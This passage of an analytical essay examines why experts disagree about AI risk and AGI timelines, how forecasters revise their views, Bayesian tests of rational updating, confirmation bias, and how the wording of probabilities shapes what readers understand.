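By contrast, other people's opinions were among the strongest cruxes. Concerned participants would lower their estimate to 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds, and the sceptics would raise theirs to 1% if superforecasters did. Each group would respond mainly to its own side. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence.

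### Readings for AI experts

The adversarial collaboration took weeks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried a reading of less than five minutes. The 111 participants were mostly academic machine-learning researchers, and each was randomly assigned one of four texts:

- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why AI may not do what people want
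- Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it did not mention AGI or extinction

Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale before and after reading. They did not give a probability or a date. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not significantly, and the four texts had similar effects. Field takes this as evidence that experts hold robust worldviews.

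The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 per text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, roughly one point on the five-point scale. Using the earlier answers as well would help, but a text's effect would still have to be large to be detected.

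Field also suggests that some sceptical experts do not know the arguments. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration remained sceptical after learning the arguments.

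### Revisions over months and years

Experts and forecasters do change their minds when AI itself changes. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on the scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months. This is consistent with events changing people's minds more than opponents do, but it doesn't prove it, because impact is a less divisive subject than extinction.

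Individual answers were less orderly than the averages. About 15% of these panelists raised their answers by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some presumably had reasons for the change, and others may just have answered a difficult question differently the second time. The remaining 74% stayed within one level, but one level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so some of them could have changed their minds considerably.

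The longest published record of individual revisions comes from the AI Futures Project, which lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
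| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The earliest entries are rough. Lifland worked out the first two from the chances Kokotajlo had given for 2040 (30%, then 40%), and the November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", not AGI.

Lifland has been unusually candid about why he changed his own forecasts. In 2022 he brought his median ten years closer after badly underestimating AI's progress on two benchmarks. In mid-2024 he moved it again, and now recalls only that this was at least partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In 2025, corrections to the group's forecasting model led him to a later date. The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in January 2026, mostly because Lifland changed his. They are colleagues who chose to work together, so their convergence is weak evidence about whether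 opponents would converge.

In November 2026 the group reversed direction. Everyone who wrote its update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the earliest forecast among them was a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. This milestone differs from the AGI in the table, but the change was large for people who had followed the subject for years, and its main cause was METR's new estimate rather than a new argument.

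Most forecasters had more reason to move their dates earlier than later. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with what had happened:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
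| Length of software task AI completes with 80% reliability | Most LEAP panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

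Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most panelists' but still far too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether the faster trend would last, and many of the forecasts therefore landed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Events overall moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so that scenario, which many people considered extreme, was one of the more accurate forecasts. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

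A long list of forecasts that were too low does not by itself show that forecasters were too slow to update, because the misses are not independent. If AI's abilities improve faster than expected, forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so many misses may reflect a single surprise. Todd's own forecasts became more accurate after a correction in late 2025. If they had kept missing in the same direction, that would have been much stronger evidence of a failure to learn.

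### Testing whether revisions are rational

Researchers can test revisions without knowing what the right forecast was, because Bayes' rule requires a person's current belief to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance can think next month's news is equally likely to move them to 10% or to 30%. But someone who says "20%, though I'll probably be at 30% by spring", and sees no offsetting chance of a fall, already has reason to say more than 20%.

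*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives a test that compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a person follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up more certain.

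For example, before two coin tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

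Now take a forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 10% to 20%, back to 10%, and then to 30%:

movement = 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.06

change in uncertainty = (0.30 × 0.70) − (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.21 − 0.09 = +0.12

This forecaster changed their mind three times and ended up less certain, with uncertainty rising by 0.12 instead of falling by 0.06. That doesn't show they updated badly, because the rule holds only on average across everything that might have happened. Suppose someone at 10% is waiting for a test result that has a one-in-three chance of taking them to 30% and a two-in-three chance of taking them to 0%. Their expected future belief is 10%, as it should be, and the expected movement and expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.02. Yet one time in three they will correctly move to 30% and become more uncertain.

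A single path of forecasts can be suspicious only if it contains a lot of movement. For someone who updates rationally from a starting point of 10%, expected movement cannot exceed the initial uncertainty of 0.09, so total movement above 1.8 would occur at most 5% of the time. The forecaster's 0.06 is far below that. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single path of very small changes can never rule out rational updating, because the person may not have received any informative news. A sceptic who stays at 0.1% for ten years is therefore not necessarily stubborn.

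Median dates are even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be likely for some rational person, because expected values, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale. Medians are no easier to judge than expected values, and they also move later as time passes without AGI arriving. The changes in Kokotajlo's median from 2070 to 2027 and then to 2030 therefore cannot show whether he updated too much. His probabilities for one fixed event, such as AGI by 2040, would be more useful, but they would still be only one sequence of forecasts.

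Augenblick and Rabin pooled the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified, so people who forecast world events seem, if anything, to change their minds too much. Repeating the test for AGI would be difficult because everyone forecasting the same event reacts to the same news, and surprising news would make all their forecasts look unusual at once. Researchers would need many separate AI questions with fixed dates, and repeated answers to each. They would also have to watch for careless answers, which add movement without adding knowledge.

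Forecasters can update too much on ordinary questions and still update too little on important ones. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters may likewise adjust their dates too much after each new model and too little after a real change of trend. Todd's halfway forecasts fit the underreaction to strong evidence, but nobody has tested either effect on AI timelines.

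### Why the disagreement lasts

Robert Aumann proved that two people who follow Bayes' rule, start from the same prior and fully know each other's current probabilities cannot go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes the usual objection that real people rarely start from the same prior. In the adversarial collaboration, everyone had a good idea of what the other side thought and why, but they still disagreed, so either some of them reasoned badly or they started from different priors.

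*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) favours an explanation close to stubbornness. It suggests that participants in the tournament looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where they did not risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. It reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimation does suggest a bias, but the difference between long-run and short-run forecasts is also what one would expect from someone who sincerely believes that AI is safe until it becomes far more capable than people.

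Another possible explanation is that the participants already knew the arguments, as may have the self-described experts at Kestin and Soares's event, none of whom raised their estimates. This is plausible for the concerned participants, who worked on the subject, and partly plausible for the sceptics, who had finished the tournament about five months before. It is less plausible for AI researchers in general, since most of Field's respondents barely knew one of the central ideas. It would also explain only why talking made so little difference, not why the estimates were so far apart to begin with.

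Different background assumptions explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is about how quickly AI will change the world. The two groups gave almost the same chance (90% and 88%) that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned participants. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including mass death and widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%.

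*How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025) helps explain why the lack of movement surprised people. In theory, people should expect good evidence to move an opponent closer to their own view, because they expect the evidence to support that view. Participants in the paper's experiments predicted this, even on politically charged questions. Both sides of a debate can therefore expect the other to change its view more, in which case at least one will be wrong.

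A background assumption can be a form of stubbornness if people let nothing count against it. The sceptics, however, named events that would raise their estimate tenfold, and the concerned participants named one that would cut theirs by more than two thirds. Most of the cruxes will have an answer by 2030, and the institute could then check whether the participants meant it by asking the same 22 people for new estimates and comparing them with what they said they would do.

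## Do people look for evidence against what they believe?

Confirmation bias might explain why so many people keep their views on AI after hearing the other side. The term covers at least four habits: testing a belief by looking for cases that fit it, choosing sources that agree with it, judging contrary evidence more harshly, and avoiding bad news. A person can have one of these habits without the others, and not all of them make beliefs less accurate.

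### Looking for cases that fit

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal, he told them whether it fit the rule. Many students guessed something like "numbers going up in twos" and proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12, which also fit. The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one.

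Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that looking for cases that fit a belief is often the fastest way to discover that it is wrong. Suppose a doctor believes that everyone with a certain rash has a rare disease, and that nobody else has it. In a town of 1,000 people, 10 have the rash and 10 have the disease, but only 5 have both. Testing someone with the rash has a 50% chance of proving the doctor wrong, while testing someone without it has about a 0.5% chance (5 in 990). Wason's students failed because every set that fitted their rule also fitted the real one, so none of the sets they tried could have proved them wrong.

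A person who believes that AI will soon replace programmers can learn a lot by giving it programming work, because the AI may fail. Collecting news stories about AI's successes is much less useful, since those stories would appear whether or not programmers were about to be replaced.

### Choosing, judging and avoiding

People tend to choose information that supports their existing views. In 2009, William Hart and colleagues combined the results of dozens of experiments that let people pick what to read, and found that this preference was moderate. It could reverse when opposing information was useful for something people were trying to do. An investor in AI companies may have a better reason to read the sceptics than someone who only argues about AI online.

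In the classic experiment on judging evidence harshly, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against it, two invented studies with opposite findings on whether it deters murder. They swapped the studies' methods, so that the method supporting deterrence for some students opposed it for others. Students tended to find a study more convincing when they liked its result, and afterwards said their views had become stronger. That last finding relies on people's own reports of how their views had changed, which are unreliable.

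Some harshness toward contrary evidence is reasonable. A person with good grounds for thinking AGI is decades away should suspect an error in a study that puts it next year, just as they would suspect a bathroom scale that showed them losing 20 kilos overnight. Lord and his colleagues accepted this, but thought it was a mistake to then treat the study's supposed weakness as more support for the belief that led the person to dismiss it.

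Some people also avoid news because it would feel bad, whether or not it contradicts what they believe. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, decline a genetic test that would tell them whether they will get it. *How do People Really Think about Climate Change?* (Sunstein, 2018) describes an experiment by Eil and Rao in which people received feedback on their intelligence and looks. Those who got bad feedback gave it too little weight and became averse to learning more. *How people update their beliefs about climate change* (Kube, Wullenkord and colleagues, 2024) cites eye-tracking research in which optimistic people spent particularly little time looking at bad news about the climate.

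The habits of seeking agreement and avoiding bad news can conflict when people read about AI. Someone who expects a catastrophe would choose alarming articles if they wanted agreement, and reassuring ones if they wanted to avoid bad news. Someone who thinks AI is harmless would choose reassuring articles for both reasons. A researcher who only counted clicks might conclude that the worried person was open-minded and the other was biased, even if both had the same two habits.

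### Words that point one way

The wording of a forecast can also influence which reasons people think of. Teigen (2025) calls this effect directionality in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a talk about nearly forty years of research on it. "A small chance" draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, and "doubtful" to the possibility that it won't. In the 1990s, Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people to complete sentences containing such phrases. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because…", people gave reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because…", they gave reasons against one, such as new oil fields.

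Whether a phrase leads people to think of reasons for or against an event is separate from the probability they take it to mean. In an experiment reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), 481 British participants took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "there is a small possibility" to mean about 19%. Yet when they had to choose a reason to finish a sentence about a flood, 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason it would not happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility".

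This research predicts that "a 10% chance of AGI by 2027" will make people think of reasons it might arrive, while "a 90% chance of no AGI by 2027" will make them think of reasons it won't. A climate experiment in the same paper comes close to testing this. Each of its 802 participants read one of four statements about the world warming by 3°C, all attributed to the United Nations' climate panel.

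| Statement | Thought it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Estimated number of scientists in 100 who would agree |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 34% | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 75% | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 79% | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 39% | 40 |

The numerical forecast drew attention to the event happening, even though the probability was low. The opposite forecast was in words, so the experiment did not compare two percentages. People may also react differently to forecasts about AI than to forecasts about the climate. The effect on worry is unclear. Average concern was about the same for all four statements, but in a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

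A forecast's direction may also matter when several people repeat it. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, showed 597 people one analyst's prediction about a share price and then an identical one from a second analyst. Participants thought a rise was more likely when two analysts saw "a chance" of it than when one did, but less likely when two were "not completely certain" of it than when one was. They took "a chance" to mean about 42% and "not completely certain" to mean about 52%. Two independent forecasts can justify a bigger change than one, but that does not explain why the lower forecast raised expectations and the higher one lowered them. Numerical forecasts also reinforced each other, though less strongly.

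Asking about an event can make it seem more likely. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed nearly 2,000 national security officials from more than forty countries. For 280 questions, he randomly gave some officials one version and others the opposite, such as the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. If questions about AGI had the same effect, and the extra ten points were split evenly between the two versions, asking for the chance that AGI arrives by 2030 would give an average about five points too high. Asking for the chance that it doesn't would make the implied chance of arrival about five points too low.

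Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine why a statement is true than why it is false, or that they tend to agree with statements. He advises officials to look for information that would disprove what they believe and to consider several possibilities at once. His experiment did not test that advice, but it did test a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier officials had been. The explanation made officials more accurate, almost entirely because they became more cautious.

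In all these experiments, people judged or explained statements but did not look anything up. The main experiments on AI forecasts did not track what evidence people looked for either. Menon and Zhang and Aoki and colleagues measured what people believed or wanted after seeing a date or a job-loss estimate. The paper on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggests that participants may have sought confirmation, but its evidence is their forecasts, not a record of what they read. A direct test would show people a timeline forecast, offer them articles for and against it, and record which ones they opened.

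### Numbers and the wish to wait

Many intelligence agencies avoid numerical probabilities, partly because they fear that a precise figure will make a guess look scientific and rush officials into decisions. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested for these effects with 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and about 1,500 members of the public. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, and most also read about a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces abroad. Some got the probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others got numbers, such as 65%. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

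People were more willing to wait when they read probabilities as numbers instead of words. The effect was largest in a group of 199 officials who read only about the hostage rescue. Their average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Their support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers. In the other group of 208 officials, numbers made no significant difference to support for acting.

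The number may have made the rescue look less promising because people had taken "likely" to mean more than 65%. But participants in Teigen and colleagues' study took "rather likely" to mean about 68%, which suggests that any such gap was small. Confusion is not an obvious explanation either, since participants who saw numbers were no less confident in their decisions. Perhaps people who see "65%" also think of the other 35%.

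People who want more information don't necessarily want evidence against their view. An official who waits could spend the time collecting reports that support the raid. Participants also lost nothing by waiting, whereas a government that waits for better evidence about AGI may lose the time it needed to prepare. In a second experiment, in which participants made their own estimates, Friedman and colleagues found that those who had to answer in percentages were more overconfident than those who answered in words, especially if they were poor forecasters.

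### Good news and bad news

Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (*How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, 2016) studied how people respond to news that is better or worse than they expected. They sorted 302 Americans into strong, moderate and weak believers in man-made climate change, told them that many scientists expected warming of up to 6°F, and asked for their own estimates. They then asked half the participants to assume that scientists now expected only 1 to 5°F, and the other half to assume 7 to 11°F. They later repeated the experiment without first mentioning the 6°F figure.

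The table shows how far average estimates moved, in degrees Fahrenheit. The last two columns show these changes as learning weights, calculated from each group's average starting estimate and the midpoint of the new range (3 or 9 degrees), assuming the repeat used the same ranges.

| Experiment | Belief | Starting estimate | Good news | Bad news | Weight, good news | Weight, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
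| Original | Strong | 6.3 | −0.9 | Almost +2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| | Moderate | 5.9 | About −1.5 | About +1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Weak | 3.6 | About −1 | About 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Repeat | Strong | 5.3 | −1.4 | +2.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| | Moderate | 5.6 | −1.6 | +1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| | Weak | 4.2 | −1.85 | +1.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Sunstein and colleagues conclude that strong believers respond more to bad news and weak believers more to good news, so the same mixed evidence could drive them further apart. The weights make this conclusion less convincing for strong believers. In the repeat, strong believers moved further after bad news only because it was further from what they already thought, and they closed the same share of the gap either way. Weak believers still responded more to good news by this measure, but their weights above 1 mean that they went past the middle of the new range. They may have reasoned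 that if scientists had lowered their estimates by a few degrees, they should lower their own too. If so, the changes in degrees are a better measure than the weights.

Sunstein offers two explanations for the asymmetry. People may welcome news that vindicates them, even when it is bad for the planet. Or they may be following Bayes' rule from a lopsided prior. A person whose single best guess is 6 degrees may think 7 much more plausible than 5, in which case news of 7 should move them more than news of 5. The experiments recorded only the best guess, so their results can't distinguish the two.

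Kube and colleagues criticise the design for using one belief and invented news. Their two experiments, with 278 and 306 participants, used 16 consequences of climate change and real scientific estimates of how likely each one was. Participants did not give more weight to good news than to bad. This result is evidence against a general preference for good news about the climate. The experiments are a weaker test of whether believers and doubters lean in opposite directions, because the sample may have contained few doubters. In the first experiment, participants were 30 years old on average and nearly half had a university degree.

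A later timeline for AGI is good news to someone who fears it, but it also suggests that they were too alarmed. If Sunstein and colleagues are right, the people most worried about AI should change their minds less when forecasters push their dates later than when forecasters pull them earlier. An experiment to test this would need to use earlier and later dates that are equally far from each person's own estimate.

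### Learning by using AI

People also learn about AI by using it. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Those who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who did not. Among users, the estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher for each additional ten hours of use a week, even when the researchers compared people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupational group.

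Workers' fear also varied with what they used AI for. Those with above-average fear were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology, while those with below-average fear were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think that people who watch AI do a central part of their job conclude that it could replace them, while people who use it for drafts see it as an assistant.

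This would be a good test of a belief, since AI can fail at a task whatever the worker expects. But the survey does not show that using AI causes fear. Workers who already feel threatened may use AI more to keep up, and employers who push their staff to use it may also be the ones talking about layoffs. The link is also modest, given that the median user spends only five hours a week with AI.

Hartley and colleagues also found no statistically significant effect of AI on job advertisements or layoffs in the most exposed occupations, and say that workers' fears "are not borne out". It is too early to say that, because the two years workers were asked to consider have not yet ended for any of them. The researchers did not ask about job loss until after their first survey, in December 2024.

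### What a missed date shows

When a forecast date passes without AGI, this is usually weak evidence about the forecaster, though people may treat it as decisive. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gave it 50%. If it doesn't arrive, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 50%, so the evidence favours the first by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally should now be about 64% confident that the first is the better guide. If AGI does arrive by then, the evidence favours the second by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 to 1.

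The evidence is weaker still if the date was only the single most likely year. If 2027 passes without the predicted event, the evidence favors someone who gave that year a 2% chance over someone who gave it 20% by only 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. It would favor a forecaster who said 10% or 2% over one who had been 99% sure by at least 90 to 1.

Most people judge forecasters less precisely, and wording can affect their judgment. Teigen told one group about two forecasters, one who thought it "possible" that oil would reach $20 and another who thought it "not quite certain". Two thirds of the group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. He told another group that oil had reached $20, and two thirds of that group said the first forecaster was more right. People gave more credit to the forecaster whose wording suggested a lower probability.

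The same thing can happen when an event does not occur. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment with 258 people, about half of whom rated a financial adviser who had said either that a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. Participants found the adviser who had said "unlikely" more credible when the share fell, but preferred the one who had said "20%" when it rose. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027, a forecaster who called it "unlikely" may therefore get more credit than one who said "20%", even if they meant the same thing.

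### Tests fixed in advance

People can guard against such judgments by deciding beforehand what will count as evidence. Forecasters need to do this as much as their readers do. Friedman cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts take full credit for predictions that come true and explain away those that don't. Someone who has written down what they expect to see by a certain date will find it harder to say afterwards that they were nearly right.

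A 2025 proposal to reconsider, in 2028, the focus on doom is a test of this kind. Setting a date is useful because it commits people to a review, but survival until then would be almost no evidence about whether the focus was justified. If one person gave a 2% chance of catastrophe before 2028 and another gave 0.01%, survival would favour the second estimate by only about 1.02 to 1. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come later, so they would also have predicted survival.

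A review would reveal more if it covered milestones that should come before a catastrophe, such as AI that does most of a leading company's research without human help. Take three milestones to which a worried forecaster gives chances of 80%, 70% and 60% by 2028, and a sceptic gives 30%, 20% and 10%. If none of them happens and each forecaster had treated the three as independent, the evidence favours the sceptic by:

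(0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.504 ÷ 0.024 = 21 to 1

Real milestones are rarely independent. If the easiest always comes first, missing it means missing all three, and the ratio is only 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5 to 1. Adding more milestones of the same kind makes a list look stricter without making it much more informative. A better list would include milestones that could be missed for different reasons, such as ones about AI's abilities, its effect on employment and whether developers can keep it under control.

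The people setting the test also need to agree on what happens if its conditions change. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments restrict AI in 2027 and the forecast date passes, the forecast's supporters could say it no longer applied, and critics could call that an excuse. Both sides can avoid this argument by agreeing now on what counts as a slowdown. They should also write down what would count against the sceptics, because people could never learn that they had worried too little from a review triggered only by missed dates.

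## How can a forecast be worded so that readers take it as meant?

Forecasters control how they word a forecast, though not what its readers already believe. Researchers have tested different wordings of climate reports, election forecasts and official statistics on thousands of readers. Their results apply only partly to AGI forecasts, mainly because nobody can check an AGI forecast against earlier cases.

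### "Likely" and "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, often expresses probabilities in words and publishes a table of what they mean. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel had meant in each. One group saw no explanation of the words, and a second could open the IPCC's table at any time. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

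| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

A number in the sentence itself conveys a forecast better than a glossary does. Readers took the IPCC's extreme probability phrases to mean something closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%, and without numbers the median reader made no distinction between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Adding numbers to the text cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, while access to only a table defining the phrases helped slightly.

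The test sentences may have caused some of the confusion. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to balance the phrases, and three of the rewritten sentences had double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". But participants answered similarly for all sentences that used the same phrase, and two of the three "very unlikely" sentences had no double negative.

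In a later study of 24 countries, readers in every country also misinterpreted the phrases, and adding numbers helped in all of them, according to Fordham University. Even with numbers, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions, Verma, Howgego and Padma report. Budescu told them that some participants may have let their own views of the events influence their answers. That could easily happen with AGI too. A reader who thinks it is decades away may take "likely by 2027" to mean much less than the forecaster intended.

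Budescu and colleagues also advise authors to define the event precisely. In their experiment, people took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways, so vagueness may not be the cause, but "AGI" is vaguer than either event description.

Budescu (2016) later suggested that IPCC authors be allowed to narrow a phrase's range when their data allow it, for example from 60–85% to 65–75%. Readers notice such differences. In the 2009 experiment, participants thought "very likely" could mean a range of probabilities about 11 points wide when they saw narrow ranges and 23 points wide when they saw the IPCC's. AGI forecasters have reason to be cautious about narrow ranges, which would suggest better evidence than anyone has.

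Vague words can also mislead people who have to act on them. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that an invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this case and reports that rounding 888,328 forecasts of world events to categories as coarse as common phrases consistently made them less accurate. The researchers could measure this only because they knew how the events had turned out. Percentages for AGI convey what the forecaster thinks more clearly than words do, but there is no such evidence that the difference between 60% and 70% reflects real knowledge.

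### Chances mistaken for margins

Numerical forecasts can also mislead readers who mistake what the numbers measure. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Participants saw their preferred candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. Under the study's assumptions about polling error, an expected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

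| Forecast that participants read | Average vote share they expected | Average chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read a candidate's win probability expected a landslide. About 9% of those who saw only a win probability gave a vote share within one point of it, probably because they had mistaken the win probability for the vote share.

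Westwood and colleagues studied turnout by having 1,171 people play a game. Players belonged to a team, could pay $1 to vote for it, and gained $2 if it won or lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw an invented win probability and vote share. Compared with even odds, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points from even and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The researchers detected no effect of vote share. The estimated effect per point was almost as large for vote share (0.13) as for win probability (0.17), but the vote share estimate was very uncertain because the shares only ranged from 40% to 60%.

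The election forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the first experiment were underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, could not see where Silver got this, but the table supports him, because readers shown an 87% chance of winning estimated it at 70%. Those shown a vote share were even further off, at 60%. Which format misleads more therefore depends on what readers need to know, since the win probability gave them a better idea of who would win and the vote share gave them a better idea of the margin.

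Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agrees that people misread win probabilities but doubts that this lowers turnout. The misreading is smallest in close races, where a few missing voters could matter most, and four of their studies, with 854 people in total, found no significant effect on voting intentions. Westwood's team replied that intentions are a poor test, since 93% of their own participants said they would vote. Gelman said he didn't know. In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues followed 1,327 Americans through the 2022 midterm elections and found that seeing forecasts slightly increased their intention to take part.

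This misreading is well established. In the five studies of *High Chances and Close Margins*, people treated a chance of winning as more decisive than the statistically equivalent margin. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* reports that people also bet more on basketball games when they saw chances instead of expected point margins.

Readers could confuse the probability of AGI with other kinds of percentages. Someone who reads "a 50% chance that AI can do every job by 2035" might think AI will do half of all jobs by then. The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake when it reported a share of panelists as a probability.

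The turnout result is harder to apply to AGI forecasts. Voters may stay at home because they think the result is settled, while a high probability of AGI could make people feel that action is either urgent or pointless. Election forecasters also have polls and past results to work from, but Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue in a paper quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that presidential elections are too rare to show who forecasts them well. It is even harder to show who forecasts AGI well, because it can arrive for the first time only once.

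### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

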